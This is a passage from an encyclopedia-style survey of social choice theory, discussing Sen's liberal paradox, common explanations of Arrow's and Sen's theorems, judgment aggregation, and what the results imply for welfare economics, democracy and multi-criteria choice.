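A society could instead exclude some preferences whether or not their holders agree. Sen gave a reason to consider why people want things. Suppose two states give everyone exactly the same utility. In one, the government has taxed a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, the poor person gains just as much by torturing the rich one. A welfarist must judge the two states equally good, because welfarism considers only utility. Chang uses this example to argue that a liberal measure of social welfare should ignore sadistic and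 racist satisfactions. But someone must then judge which preferences are objectionable, and that judgment may itself be illiberal, like the prude's objection to Lewd's wish to read the book.

### Giving up the values that conflict with it

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite conclusion from Sen. They proved that any continuous method of ranking social states that considers anything besides individual utility sometimes violates Weak Pareto. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) dates their result to 2001 and notes that some results of John Weymark (1993) and Kotaro Suzumura (2001) are formally equivalent to it.

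The proof needs only some good, such as money, that everybody wants more of. Suppose everyone has the same utility in x as in y, but society prefers x because it respects somebody's rights. Now give everyone in y a little more money. By continuity, society still prefers x if the amount is small enough. But everyone is now better off in y than in x, so this preference violates Weak Pareto.

Kaplow and Shavell concluded that anyone who gives independent weight to fairness must sometimes favour a law that makes everybody worse off. They considered this a serious objection to all notions of fairness, including liberal rights, whereas Sen had used a similar conflict as an objection to the Pareto principle. A proof that two principles conflict cannot determine which one to give up, so Kaplow and Shavell also need an argument that unanimous preferences should always prevail. They argue that it is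 perverse to follow a principle that benefits nobody, not even the people it is meant to protect. This is persuasive when the principle is an abstract rule about fairness, but less so in Sen's example, where the Pareto principle ranks the reluctant person reading the book above the willing person reading it.

Their theorem also depends on continuity. A rule that ranks states by total utility and uses respect for rights to break ties always gives an ordering and satisfies Weak Pareto, but it is not welfarist. The theorem does not apply to this rule because one extra penny can reverse its ranking of two states. Such a rule gives rights very little weight, since any gain in total utility outweighs them.

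Chang would give fairness a larger role, following the Pareto principle when everyone agrees and using fairness to decide whose interests should prevail when people disagree. To avoid Sen's theorem, he makes rights alienable, so that nobody can invoke one against an outcome that everyone prefers. His social welfare functions give a complete and transitive ranking of states, but they violate conditions that theorists often impose, such as continuity and independence. He thinks these conditions are too strict because they exclude reasonable theories of fairness. His argument shows that someone can value both fairness and the Pareto principle, but it depends on the claim that rights should be tradable, which the example of the mine owner calls into question.

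### How much the paradox matters

Critics have often doubted that Sen's condition describes anything liberals believe. Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* reviews the debates of the 1970s and 1990s and finds that critics in both periods concluded that Sen's liberalism is rather "illiberal". A liberal can hold that nobody may force Prude to read a book without holding that the world is better if he doesn't read it. On that view, liberalism provides no ranking of social states that the Pareto principle could contradict.

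This reduces the theorem's importance for political philosophy more than for economics. Welfare economists do rank social states, and they usually treat the Pareto principle as the least controversial part of the ranking. They face Sen's problem if they also want the ranking to reflect people's rights, but if they leave rights out, they may recommend a policy that liberals would forbid. Sen (1996) thought the paradox was also useful for understanding what "preference" and "unanimity" mean, and how people form preferences when their lives are interdependent.

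Serious conflicts may also be rare in practice. In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), the economist Dennis Mueller asks which rights people would agree to when writing a constitution together. He finds that constitutional rights can produce a similar paradox, but that such conflicts will be unlikely, and will do little harm when they occur, if the writers choose the right actions to protect. His argument does not help much with rights that a society inherited or that a majority chose for its own benefit.

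### Republican freedom, different perspectives and uncertainty

Later authors have found that the conflict also arises under other accounts of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, under which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. A wife whose husband would punish her for going out alone is unfree on this account even if she prefers to stay at home. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, defines this idea formally and finds that it closely resembles minimal liberalism, so it conflicts with Weak Pareto and an unrestricted domain in the same way. He argues that republicans cannot easily avoid the conflict by restricting the domain, because freedom that depends on other people happening to have tolerant preferences is not freedom in the republican sense.

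Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem in 2019 to societies in which people understand and describe the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance, Chung proved that individual rights can still clash with the Pareto principle in such societies, despite some hope that allowing for different perspectives would soften the conflict.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a planner who must choose without knowing what will happen. Each person i has a utility function uᵢ and a number cᵢ(p) for each probability distribution p over the possible events. The number is zero for the distributions that the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The planner has a utility function u₀ and numbers c₀(p) of the same kind. Nakamura imposes two conditions:

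- *Constant Pareto.* If everyone finds one certain outcome at least as good as another, so does the planner.
- *Liberalism.* If two options matter only to person i, and person i finds one at least as good as the other, so does the planner.

He assumes that for each person there is a pair of outcomes where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. The two conditions then hold exactly when there are nonnegative weights αᵢ such that u₀ is the weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, and c₀(p) is at least αᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every distribution p.

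Since c₀(p) has to be zero for some distribution, cᵢ(p) must be zero there for everyone with a positive weight. The planner can therefore give everyone some weight only if there is a distribution that they all find most plausible. If one person finds a 50% chance of rain most plausible and another finds 51% most plausible, the planner has to ignore one of them completely.

Nakamura's version of Liberalism is much weaker than Sen's because it applies only when everybody else is indifferent. Like Hillinger and Lapham's principle, it follows from a Pareto condition. The problem therefore comes from disagreement about what is likely to happen, not from meddlesome preferences, and it arises even if each person cares only about their own affairs.

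## Explanations that cover both Arrow's and Sen's theorems

Sen's conflict remains under most changes to the definition of a right, much as Arrow's does under most changes to his conditions. In both theorems, society ranks some pairs of alternatives separately, and the resulting preferences are inconsistent. Several authors have therefore looked for a common cause.

### How one right makes a dictator

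The first stage of the general proof shows that, under Arrow's conditions, a person who is decisive over one pair of alternatives is decisive over every pair. Minimal liberalism makes two people decisive over one pair each. So if person 1 has the right to choose between pink walls (x) and white walls (y) at home, person 1 also decides matters such as the level of taxes, whatever the others think.

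Person 2's right spreads in the same way. If person 1 wants high taxes and person 2 wants low ones, society has to prefer each to the other, which is impossible. Even a single right makes its holder a dictator.

This argument uses more of Arrow's conditions than Sen's theorem does. Two simple rules give person 1 a right over x and y without making anyone a dictator:

- *Without Independence.* Society adopts person 2's ordering if the two people rank x and y the same way, and person 1's ordering if they do not. The result is always an ordering and follows unanimous preferences. Person 1 always prevails on x and y, but person 2 prevails on everything else whenever they agree about that pair.
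- *Without transitivity.* Society adopts every unanimous preference and person 1's preference between x and y, and is otherwise indifferent. Person 1 shares all of these preferences, so they never form a cycle.

Sen's theorem shows that no such rule can also give a second person a right. At a single profile, the two rights and the unanimous preferences form a cycle, so his proof does not need to show that power over one pair extends to another.

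Decisiveness explains less about Arrow's theorem than about Sen's, because Arrow's conditions don't give any individual decisive power. The second stage of the general proof has to establish that someone has it. Majority voting gives no individual special power, and it can still produce cycles.

### Information that the rule never receives

In his Nobel lecture, Sen traces Arrow's result to a shortage of information. Arrow excluded comparisons of utility between people from the start. Sen points out that Arrow's other conditions together also prevent a society from considering inequality by looking at who is rich and who is poor in each state, although none does so explicitly.

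Suppose, for example, that Peter and Paul are the only two people, and society approves a transfer from Peter to Paul when Paul is destitute. Independence alone would let society reject a transfer to Paul when he is rich. But by siding with Paul against Peter once, society makes him semi-decisive over one pair of alternatives. Arrow's conditions then make him decisive over every pair, so society must also approve the transfer when he is rich. Economists call this equal treatment of alternatives "neutrality", which Sen considers a flattering name for a restriction on information.

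Interpersonal comparisons, he says, provide "sufficient discrimination to escape impossibilities of this type". They let society treat the two transfers differently.

Sen thinks the liberal paradox also calls for more information, in this case about why people prefer one state to another. Weak Pareto and minimal liberalism both rely on the same individual orderings, which leave out these reasons. The Pareto principle therefore treats two people's agreement on a state the same way whether each gains from it or each wants to control what the other reads.

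Orderings may also omit how a state came about. Sen distinguished the *opportunity aspect* of liberty, which is whether people achieve what they would choose in their private lives, from the *process aspect*, which is whether they are in charge of the choice. A man who leaves a book unread may have decided not to read it, or a censor may have taken it away. Sen accepted that his theorem concerned only the opportunity aspect and that critics who emphasised process were right to find this incomplete, but he thought process alone would be incomplete too.

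Both diagnoses are persuasive, but together they do not give a single explanation of the two theorems. Comparing utilities across people solves Arrow's problem but not Sen's. Knowing people's reasons may resolve Sen's conflict, but it would not help three selfish people divide six units, since their reasons are already obvious.

### Transitive and cyclic voters

The mathematician Donald Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, argues that individual orderings contain the information society needs, and that Arrow's and Sen's conditions discard it. The lost information is that each person's preferences are transitive.

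He compares Condorcet's profile with a group whose members have cyclic preferences. The table shows which alternative each person prefers in each pair.

| | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condorcet's profile** | | | |
| Person 1 | A | B | A |
| Person 2 | B | B | C |
| Person 3 | A | C | C |
| **Cyclic voters** | | | |
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | A | B | C |
| Person 3 | B | C | A |

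In the second group, persons 1 and 2 prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and person 3 has the reverse cycle. In both groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An official who held a separate secret ballot on each pair could not tell which group had voted.

Saari argues that a cycle is the fair result for the second group, since two people support it and one supports its opposite. Any rule that satisfies Independence and treats everyone alike must give the first group the same result. For rules that give people different amounts of influence, he makes a similar argument about two people who can each decide the ranking of a different pair in certain circumstances. A dictatorship avoids the problem because one person's transitive preferences never form a cycle.

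The same method produces Sen's theorem. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. By the Pareto principle, society has the same cycle. Now make person 1 decisive over a and b, and person 2 decisive over a and c. Society no longer uses the other people's preferences about those pairs:

| | a or b | b or c | c or a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a | b | Not used |
| Person 2 | Not used | b | c |
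| Everyone else | Not used | b | Not used |
| Society | a | b | c |

We can fill in the unused entries so that everyone has an ordering. Person 1 gets a, b, c, person 2 gets b, c, a, and everyone else ranks b above c and can put a anywhere. This is the profile in Sen's proof. The entries that determine the social preference have not changed, so it still has a cycle. Saari and Petron note that every example of Sen's theorem can be built this way, including Gibbard's example about shirts. Wherever one person decides a pair, we can change everyone else's preference to match without affecting the result, and then everyone's preferences form the same cycle.

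Saari's remedy for Arrow's theorem is to use a rule that requires voters to have transitive preferences. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* gives the same advice and recommends the Borda count. Someone with cyclic preferences over three candidates has no first or last choice, so they cannot fill in a Borda ballot.

However, the Borda count can be computed from the pairwise votes, without the ballots. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, a candidate's score equals its total votes across all the pairwise contests. In both groups in the first table, A gets two votes against B and one against C, for a total of three, and B and C also get three each. The Borda count therefore gives a three-way tie in both cases, without distinguishing transitive voters from cyclic ones. Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle also use only pairwise majorities. Cycles arise from settling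 each pair in isolation, and all three rules avoid them, even if nobody can recover the original orderings, by considering the results for several pairs together before ranking any of them.

One could also object that Arrow asked only about people with transitive preferences, so it does not matter how a rule would treat anyone else. Saari replies that a rule's properties determine its natural domain, whatever its designers intended. He compares Arrow's theorem to requiring that, for any positive numbers a and b, some positive number c satisfy b + c = a. This is impossible when b is larger than a, but only because positive numbers are the wrong domain for subtraction.

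The analogy makes the theorem look less surprising than it is. Even if a voting rule could accept cyclic voters, restricting its domain can remove cycles, as restricting majority voting to single-peaked preferences does. Saari's account allows for this, because he argues that the pairwise votes in such a profile cannot be rearranged into a group that cyclic voters dominate. But Arrow's theorem was needed to show that transitivity alone is too weak a restriction for every non-dictatorial rule that satisfies his other conditions.

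### Barring choices that others strongly oppose

Saari and Petron use this account to propose a limit on rights. They say that a person who exercises a right by choosing x over y imposes a *strong negative externality* on anyone who ranks y above x with at least one alternative in between. They would let people exercise a right only when doing so imposes no such externality. They compare this limit to laws against loud music. They also give the example of shirt colour, which is normally a private matter but may not be where it signals support for a rival gang.

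Saari and Petron state that with this limit, rights and unanimous preferences never produce a cycle. That is true if only two people have rights, or if at least one link in the cycle comes from a unanimous preference. But it is not true in general. Suppose person 1 decides between a and b, person 2 between b and c, and person 3 between c and a:

- Person 1: a, c, b
- Person 2: b, a, c
- Person 3: c, b, a

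Society prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Each choice goes against the other two people's preferences, but only between neighbouring alternatives, so the limit never applies. In their proof, they overlook that someone can disagree with several links in a cycle by one place each. The example also contradicts their claim that everyone in such a cycle suffers a strong negative externality, which they take as a sign of a dysfunctional society.

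Where the limit does work, it can remove too many rights. In Sen's example with one copy of the book, the prude's choice that nobody read it imposes a strong negative externality on the other man, and the other man's choice to read it imposes one on the prude. Both lose their rights, which leaves only their shared preference that the prude read the book rather than the other man.

Counting the alternatives that a person ranks between two options does not distinguish harm, such as loud music keeping neighbours awake, from disapproval, such as the prude's objection to what somebody else reads. The count also depends on how finely the alternatives are described, as it does in Maskin's defence of the Borda count. And for Sen, a claim over a private matter does not depend on how strongly others object.

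### When majorities contradict themselves

A fourth explanation treats preferences as a special case of judgments about what is true. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) describes the field as a generalisation of social choice theory that began with a problem in law, the *doctrinal paradox* of Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

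| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability while a majority rejects liability. The defendant loses if the court votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes only on the conclusion. Condorcet's paradox has the same form. One majority accepts that A is better than B and another that B is better than C, but a majority rejects that A is better than C.

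List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Suppose at least two people judge a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and "not both P and Q". No rule always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything they imply, while also meeting three conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule accepts every combination of individual judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything they imply.
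- *Anonymity.* If people exchange judgments with one another, the group's judgments stay the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The court example shows why this holds for three people. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "he is not liable" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court rejects them, completeness requires it to find the defendant liable, which implies that there was a valid contract, a claim it has rejected.

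Some ways to avoid inconsistent majority judgments resemble ways to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. List and Pettit report that majority judgments are consistent if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, much as Black's median voter determines the winner when preferences are single-peaked.

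### From judgments to Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem does not follow directly from List and Pettit's, because systematicity requires more than Arrow's Independence. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) derive it from a different result. They treat the ranking x, y, z as three judgments: x is better than y, y is better than z, and x is better than z. If transitivity counts as a rule of logic, a cycle is a contradiction, and every complete and consistent set of such judgments corresponds to exactly one strict ordering.

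| Arrow's condition | The same condition for judgments |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | The rule accepts every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments |
| Social Ordering | The group's judgments are complete and consistent |
| Weak Pareto | The group accepts every proposition that all its members accept |
| Independence | The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on its members' judgments on that proposition |

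The court can meet these conditions without having a dictator. For example, it could answer "yes" to a question when all three judges do, and "no" otherwise. They all find the defendant liable exactly when they all find a valid contract and a breach, so the court's answers are always consistent. This rule violates systematicity because "yes" requires three votes and "no" requires only one.

Rankings do not allow such a difference. "x is better than y" and "y is better than z" together imply "x is better than z". If everyone accepts that y is better than z, a group that can make society accept "x is better than y" can also make it accept "x is better than z". Decisiveness spreads this way in Arrow's proof. With three or more alternatives, a chain of such steps connects every comparison to every other, including its opposite. The same groups must therefore prevail on all comparisons, unlike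 in the court's case, where no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes".

Dietrich and List then prove that there must be a dictator, using much the same method as the ultrafilter proof. They show that if each of two groups can decide the outcome, so can the people who belong to both.

The derivation gives Arrow's theorem exactly for strict preferences. With ties, it gives a slightly weaker version because the conditions on judgments become stronger than Arrow's. It does not cover rules that use utilities, so it cannot represent the comparisons Sen recommends. Porello (2010), in *Ranking judgments in arrow's setting*, works in the opposite direction, using Arrow's theorem to derive a theorem about judgments on rankings.

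### A liberal paradox for judgments

The same framework covers Sen's theorem. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, give two people the right to decide one proposition each. They assume that for any two propositions p and q on the agenda, there is a set of other propositions that is consistent with p and with q separately, but not with both together. (Either p or q may be replaced by its negation.) Then no rule that always gives consistent group judgments can respect both rights, follow unanimous judgments and accept every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.

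To prove this, let person 1 accept p and Y, let person 2 accept q and Y, and let everyone else accept Y with either p or q. Each person's judgments are consistent, but the group has to accept p because of person 1's right, q because of person 2's, and Y because everyone does, and these are inconsistent together. Sen's theorem follows if p is "x is better than y", q is "z is better than x", and Y is "y is better than z". The proof needs only one combination of judgments, so it does not use Independence. In Arrow's theorem, logical connections extend one group's power to every proposition, while here they bring two people's powers into conflict.

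The rights can be based on expertise rather than liberty. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, half of a committee's members are experts on carbon emissions and the other half are experts on how the climate responds to them. The committee lets each half decide the question it knows about.

| | Emissions are above a threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
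| Emissions experts | True | False | False |
| Climate experts | False | True | False |
| Committee | True | True | False |

The committee accepts each group's expert judgment and the unanimous judgment that there will be no warming, and so contradicts itself.

Dietrich and List show that one person can prevent this by adopting the others' judgments on every question that the others have a right to decide. If the rights are compatible and the group may leave some questions open, one person can also prevent it by having no opinion on those questions. Sen's 1976 solution also needed only one person who respected everybody else's rights.

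Without such a person, the group has to restrict either the rights or the unanimity principle. For liberal rights, Dietrich and List regard this as a moral choice about how much individual liberty matters. For expert rights, the choice also depends on which procedure is more likely to give true answers, which in turn depends on how competent the experts and the other members are.

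## What the theorem implies for welfare judgments, democracy and decisions by several criteria

Arrow designed his framework for social preferences, but theorists have also applied it to court judgments, moral dilemmas and the choice between scientific theories. Whether the theorem matters in each case depends on whether its conditions make sense there. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have each debated that question.

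### An observer who needs only one ordering

Bergson and Samuelson thought of a social welfare function as the view of an ethical observer who ranks social states for people with particular preferences. Arrow's independence condition relates the social orderings at two profiles, but this observer faces only one. Samuelson wrote that of the 2,197 possible profiles for three people and three alternatives, Bergson needs "one and only one". Ian Little made a similar objection in his remark about "a new world and a new order".

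Sen replied that Samuelson's words undermined this. Samuelson had added that the profile "could be any one", so the observer needs an ordering for every possible profile, just as Unrestricted Domain requires. Sen thought Samuelson was instead rejecting any condition that links the orderings at different profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and think the argument about the number of profiles distracted both sides.

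In this form the objection is stronger. An observer who need not be consistent across profiles can adopt person 1's ordering at some profiles and person 2's at others, which meets all of Arrow's conditions except Independence. But complete freedom is hard to accept, because if the observer reversed a judgment about income tax when people's taste in music changed, we would want to know why. Arrow wrote in 1983 that the debate gets its "bite" from the assumption that the orderings for different societies should be consistent in some way. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not imply Independence. Fleurbaey's weak independence also requires some consistency across profiles, and the rule that measures each person's share as a fraction of all the fruit satisfies it without a dictator.

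### Neutrality and the single-profile theorems

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered Samuelson with an impossibility theorem that needs only one profile. They replaced Independence with *single-profile neutrality*: if each person ranks x and y the same way they rank z and w, society must do so too. Robert Pollak gave the theorem a clearer form in 1979.

**Single-profile theorem.** Suppose every possible combination of individual preferences over three alternatives occurs somewhere in the profile. If the social ordering satisfies Weak Pareto and single-profile neutrality, there is a person whose strict preferences it always follows.

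The proof is short for two people who are never indifferent. Somewhere in the profile there are three alternatives that they rank like this:

- Person 1: x, y, z
- Person 2: z, x, y

They disagree about x and z in the same way as they disagree about y and z, so by neutrality society must treat the two pairs alike. It can't be indifferent about both, because x would then tie with y, and both people prefer x to y. So it follows the same person's preference on both pairs and, by neutrality, on every other pair on which the two disagree. Arrow's 1950 proof ends with the same profile, but he needed five others to show that power over one pair spreads to the rest, which neutrality assumes.

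The theorem requires very many alternatives. Ten people can weakly order three alternatives in 13¹⁰ ways, and a profile needs more than 5,000 alternatives to contain all these combinations. Few elections have that many candidates, but welfare economics ranks complete descriptions of society, and there could easily be enough of those.

Samuelson thought the result followed so directly from neutrality that it should trouble nobody. Suppose person 1 has all of 100 chocolates, and the observer thinks it better to give one of them to person 2, who has none. Person 2 favours this and person 1 opposes it. They have the same preferences about giving person 2 all 100, so neutrality requires the observer to favour that as well. Samuelson wrote that one need not be a strict egalitarian to be "speechless at this requirement".

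One transfer from Peter to Paul feeds Paul when he is destitute, and another buys him one more luxury car when he is rich. The two transfers have the same structure, so if a single profile contains both, then under neutrality society cannot approve the first and reject the second.

David Mayston had made the point even more starkly in 1974, with three states:

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
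| a | Starving | Well fed |
| b | Well fed, with £1 less than in c | Well fed, with £1 less than in a |
| c | Well fed | Starving |

Moving from c to b saves person 2 from starvation and costs person 1 a pound. If society approves, neutrality requires it to approve moving from b to a as well, since person 2 again gains and person 1 again loses. But that move lets person 1 starve so that person 2 can have an extra pound.

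These examples also count against Arrow's conditions taken together. Independence alone allows society to treat the two moves differently, but the combined conditions lead to a form of neutrality, as the first stage of the general proof shows. Sen concluded in 1977 that anyone who objects to neutrality has to question Arrow's theorem too, and that there "isn't much of a line to draw" between the two results. Samuelson nevertheless rejected neutrality for years while calling Arrow's conditions plausible, at least for politics. He didn't say outright until 1987 that he and Bergson rejected Independence as well.

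### Whether relying on orderings requires neutrality

After Samuelson's reply, Kemp and Ng no longer claimed that neutrality was reasonable, only that it expressed the requirement that nothing but individual orderings should count. Samuelson accepted that requirement. As *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) explains, he believed that welfare economics gained nothing from information beyond people's orderings. If Kemp and Ng were right, he was committed to neutrality whether or not he found it reasonable.

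Parks had made a similar argument. Bergson and Samuelson often wrote social welfare as W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where the numbers Uᵢ(x) represent person i's ordering. Since only the order matters, an economist may replace one person's numbers with any others that preserve it. Parks assumed that the same function W must then give the same social ranking, which does imply neutrality. But Samuelson had said in 1947 that W changes along with the numbers. If W adds two people's utilities and an economist doubles person 2's numbers, the new function is U₁ + U₂/2, and no social ranking changes. Fleurbaey and Mongin identify this as the flaw in Parks's argument, and show that Sen overlooked the same possibility when he defended Kemp and Ng.

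Another of Mayston's examples shows that orderings contain information that neutrality throws away:

- Person 1: x, z, w, y
- Person 2: w, y, x, z

Suppose person 1 ranks four options x, z, w, y, from best to worst, and person 2 ranks them w, y, x, z. Person 1 prefers x to y and z to w, and person 2 disagrees both times, so neutrality requires society to treat the two pairs alike. If the observer judges x and y to be equally good, z and w must be equally good too. But both people prefer w to y and x to z, so by Weak Pareto and transitivity society must prefer w to z. That preference makes sense, because person 1 has less at stake between z and w, which both lie between x and y in person 1's ordering, than between x and y. Person 2 has more at stake between z and w, because x and y both lie between them in person 2's ordering. These comparisons use only the orderings and require no measurement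 of utility.

Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore side with Samuelson, although they think he argued his case badly. Arrow claimed in his book that nobody could construct a Bergson social welfare function without interpersonal comparisons of utility, but he later moved towards Samuelson's view. In 1967 he called Independence "stricter than desirable", and in 1983 he agreed that there was no problem about the function's existence.

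The theorem still limits welfare economics. An economist who wants a complete ranking without a dictator, and who accepts Arrow's other conditions, must either compare people's utilities or let the ranking of two alternatives depend on preferences about a third. Economists have mostly explored utility comparisons. Fleurbaey and Mongin see no reason in principle to prefer them, and think theories of fair division, which use preferences about third alternatives, deserve more attention.

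### Riker's attack on the popular will

Samuelson was content to leave Arrow's theorem to what he called mathematical politics, but neutrality can be just as implausible there. Pollak pointed out that if some members of a jury can elect a foreman against the wishes of the rest, neutrality implies that the same members can convict the defendant against the wishes of the rest.

The political scientist William Riker drew a much more radical conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his followers take Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is "an incoherent illusion".

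Part of Riker's case is that reasonable voting methods can give different results from the same preferences. Suppose 19 people rank three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

Under plurality rule, A wins with seven first places to six each for B and C. Under the Borda count, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, B wins with 21 points to C's 20 and A's 16. In pairwise majority votes, C wins by beating both A and B 10 to 9. If the winner depends on the method, and people can reasonably disagree about the method, it is hard to say which result the voters want.

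Riker also argued that settling on one method does not solve the problem. Arrow's theorem implies that any democratic method satisfying Arrow's other conditions sometimes fails to produce an ordering. Where there is a cycle, the outcome may depend on whoever controls the agenda, and people may vote strategically. Observers see only the votes, so they often can't tell whether agenda control or strategic voting affected the result. Riker concluded that election results have no clear meaning as statements of the popular will.

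Riker defended a liberal view of democracy, on which elections only allow voters to remove officials. The risk of losing office restrains officials even if the voters who remove them have no common will, so he did not conclude that elections are useless. He rejected what he called populism, the view that election results express what the people want and should therefore become law.

Critics have replied that if election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of officials. Suppose candidate A in the table already holds office. Plurality rule keeps A in office, although a majority prefers each of the other two candidates to A. At Condorcet's profile, a majority would replace any official with some challenger, however well the official had governed. Riker's liberalism works only if elections reflect voters' views well enough that unpopular officials fear losing. Majority voting can do that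 when there is a single challenger, but Arrow's theorem does not apply to elections with only two candidates.

### Riker's historical cycles

Riker supported his argument with cases from American history. In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill for federal aid to schools. Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker believed that a majority would have passed the original bill, and that some opponents of school aid had backed the amendment to defeat the bill. If so, majorities preferred the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended one.

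The House voted on the second and third of these comparisons but not the first, so the cycle depends on Riker's estimate of how members would have voted. Gerry Mackie re-examined this and Riker's other main cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He objected that Riker's account implies that the bill's supporters were irrational, since some of them helped pass an amendment that they could see would defeat the bill. Mackie concluded that nearly all the reports of cycles in real politics, by Riker and others, were mistaken or unproven. He also argued that reasonable voting methods usually agree when people have the kinds of preferences found in practice.

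Cycles are rare in recorded elections, which supports Mackie and is good evidence against the claim that democratic decisions are usually arbitrary. It does not fully answer Riker, who thought that politicians create instability on purpose. He argued that a losing side raises a new issue to divide the majority, as opponents of slavery did before the American Civil War. Data from ordinary elections provide little evidence of how often this succeeds. Mackie also disputes Riker's reading of that period, so their disagreement is now more about history than about Arrow's theorem.

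### Legitimacy without a popular will

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn accept that Arrow's theorem applies to democratic government, because governing means trading off conflicting goals. They argue that this is why democratic institutions are needed. On their view, a decision is legitimate if the people who make it can explain the trade-off in terms of a principle they accept. They prove that some choice can always be explained this way, though not every choice can.

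Adding a fourth option, D, to Condorcet's profile illustrates how reasons can rule out some choices even when there is a cycle:

- Person 1: A, B, C, D
- Person 2: B, C, D, A
- Person 3: C, D, A, B

A committee that votes on pairs in sequence could choose D, since B beats C, A then beats B, and D then beats A. Yet everyone prefers C to D. The only majority argument for D is that it beats A, but C also beats A, so this is no reason to choose D over C. A supporter of A can point out that it beats B, which neither C nor D does. Supporters of B and C can argue similarly, since B beats C and C beats A. The committee can therefore use majority preference to reject D, but not to choose among A, B and C.

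This standard is more modest than the popular will that Riker attacked. It explains why a committee should justify its decisions, but it allows two committees with the same preferences to reach different, equally legitimate decisions. It will not satisfy someone who thinks that voters are entitled to one particular result.

Other defenders of democracy value elections because they tend to find the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this view for questions with two possible answers. If each of three voters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. This argument does not depend on there being a popular will. But when a group has to answer several connected questions, its majority judgments can contradict each other, as they did in the court's case.

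### Criteria in place of voters

One person's preferences can also form a cycle. In 1954 Kenneth May, who had proved the theorem about majority voting two years earlier, reported an experiment in which 62 students chose between possible marriage partners, two at a time. He described three of them:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
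| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Seventeen students preferred partner x to y, y to z and z to x. May explained this by treating the three criteria of intelligence, looks and wealth as voters. From best to worst, the partners are x, y, z on intelligence; y, z, x on looks; and z, x, y on wealth. This is Condorcet's profile, so someone who always chooses the partner who is better on two of the three criteria will have cyclic preferences. May argued from Arrow's theorem that we should generally expect such cycles when criteria conflict.

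The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that the theorem does not apply when the criteria are moral values. A voter could have ranked the same two alternatives differently, but telling a friend the truth always ranks above lying to her on the criterion of honesty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument, each moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way. Only one profile of rankings is therefore possible, so it makes no sense to require a method of weighing values to handle any others.

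Someone might reply that we use the same values in many decisions, and that honesty and kindness rank the options differently in each. To fit this into Arrow's framework, we would have to treat x and y as labels that stand for different options on different occasions. The encyclopedia mentions this interpretation but advises against it. It would also change Independence to require the same result in any two decisions where the values rank the options in the same way, even if the options themselves differ. This requirement, called neutrality, is no more plausible for values than for chocolates. Kindness may outweigh honesty when we decide whether to praise a bad haircut, but not when we decide whether to conceal a serious illness.

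Hurley's argument leaves some difficulties. The marriage partners also have fixed qualities, so there is only one profile, yet counting criteria still produces a cycle. Her argument shows that an acceptable way of weighing values may exist, but it does not identify it.

### Choosing between scientific theories

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but have no neutral algorithm for combining these criteria. He thought that two scientists could accept all five criteria, weight them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational.

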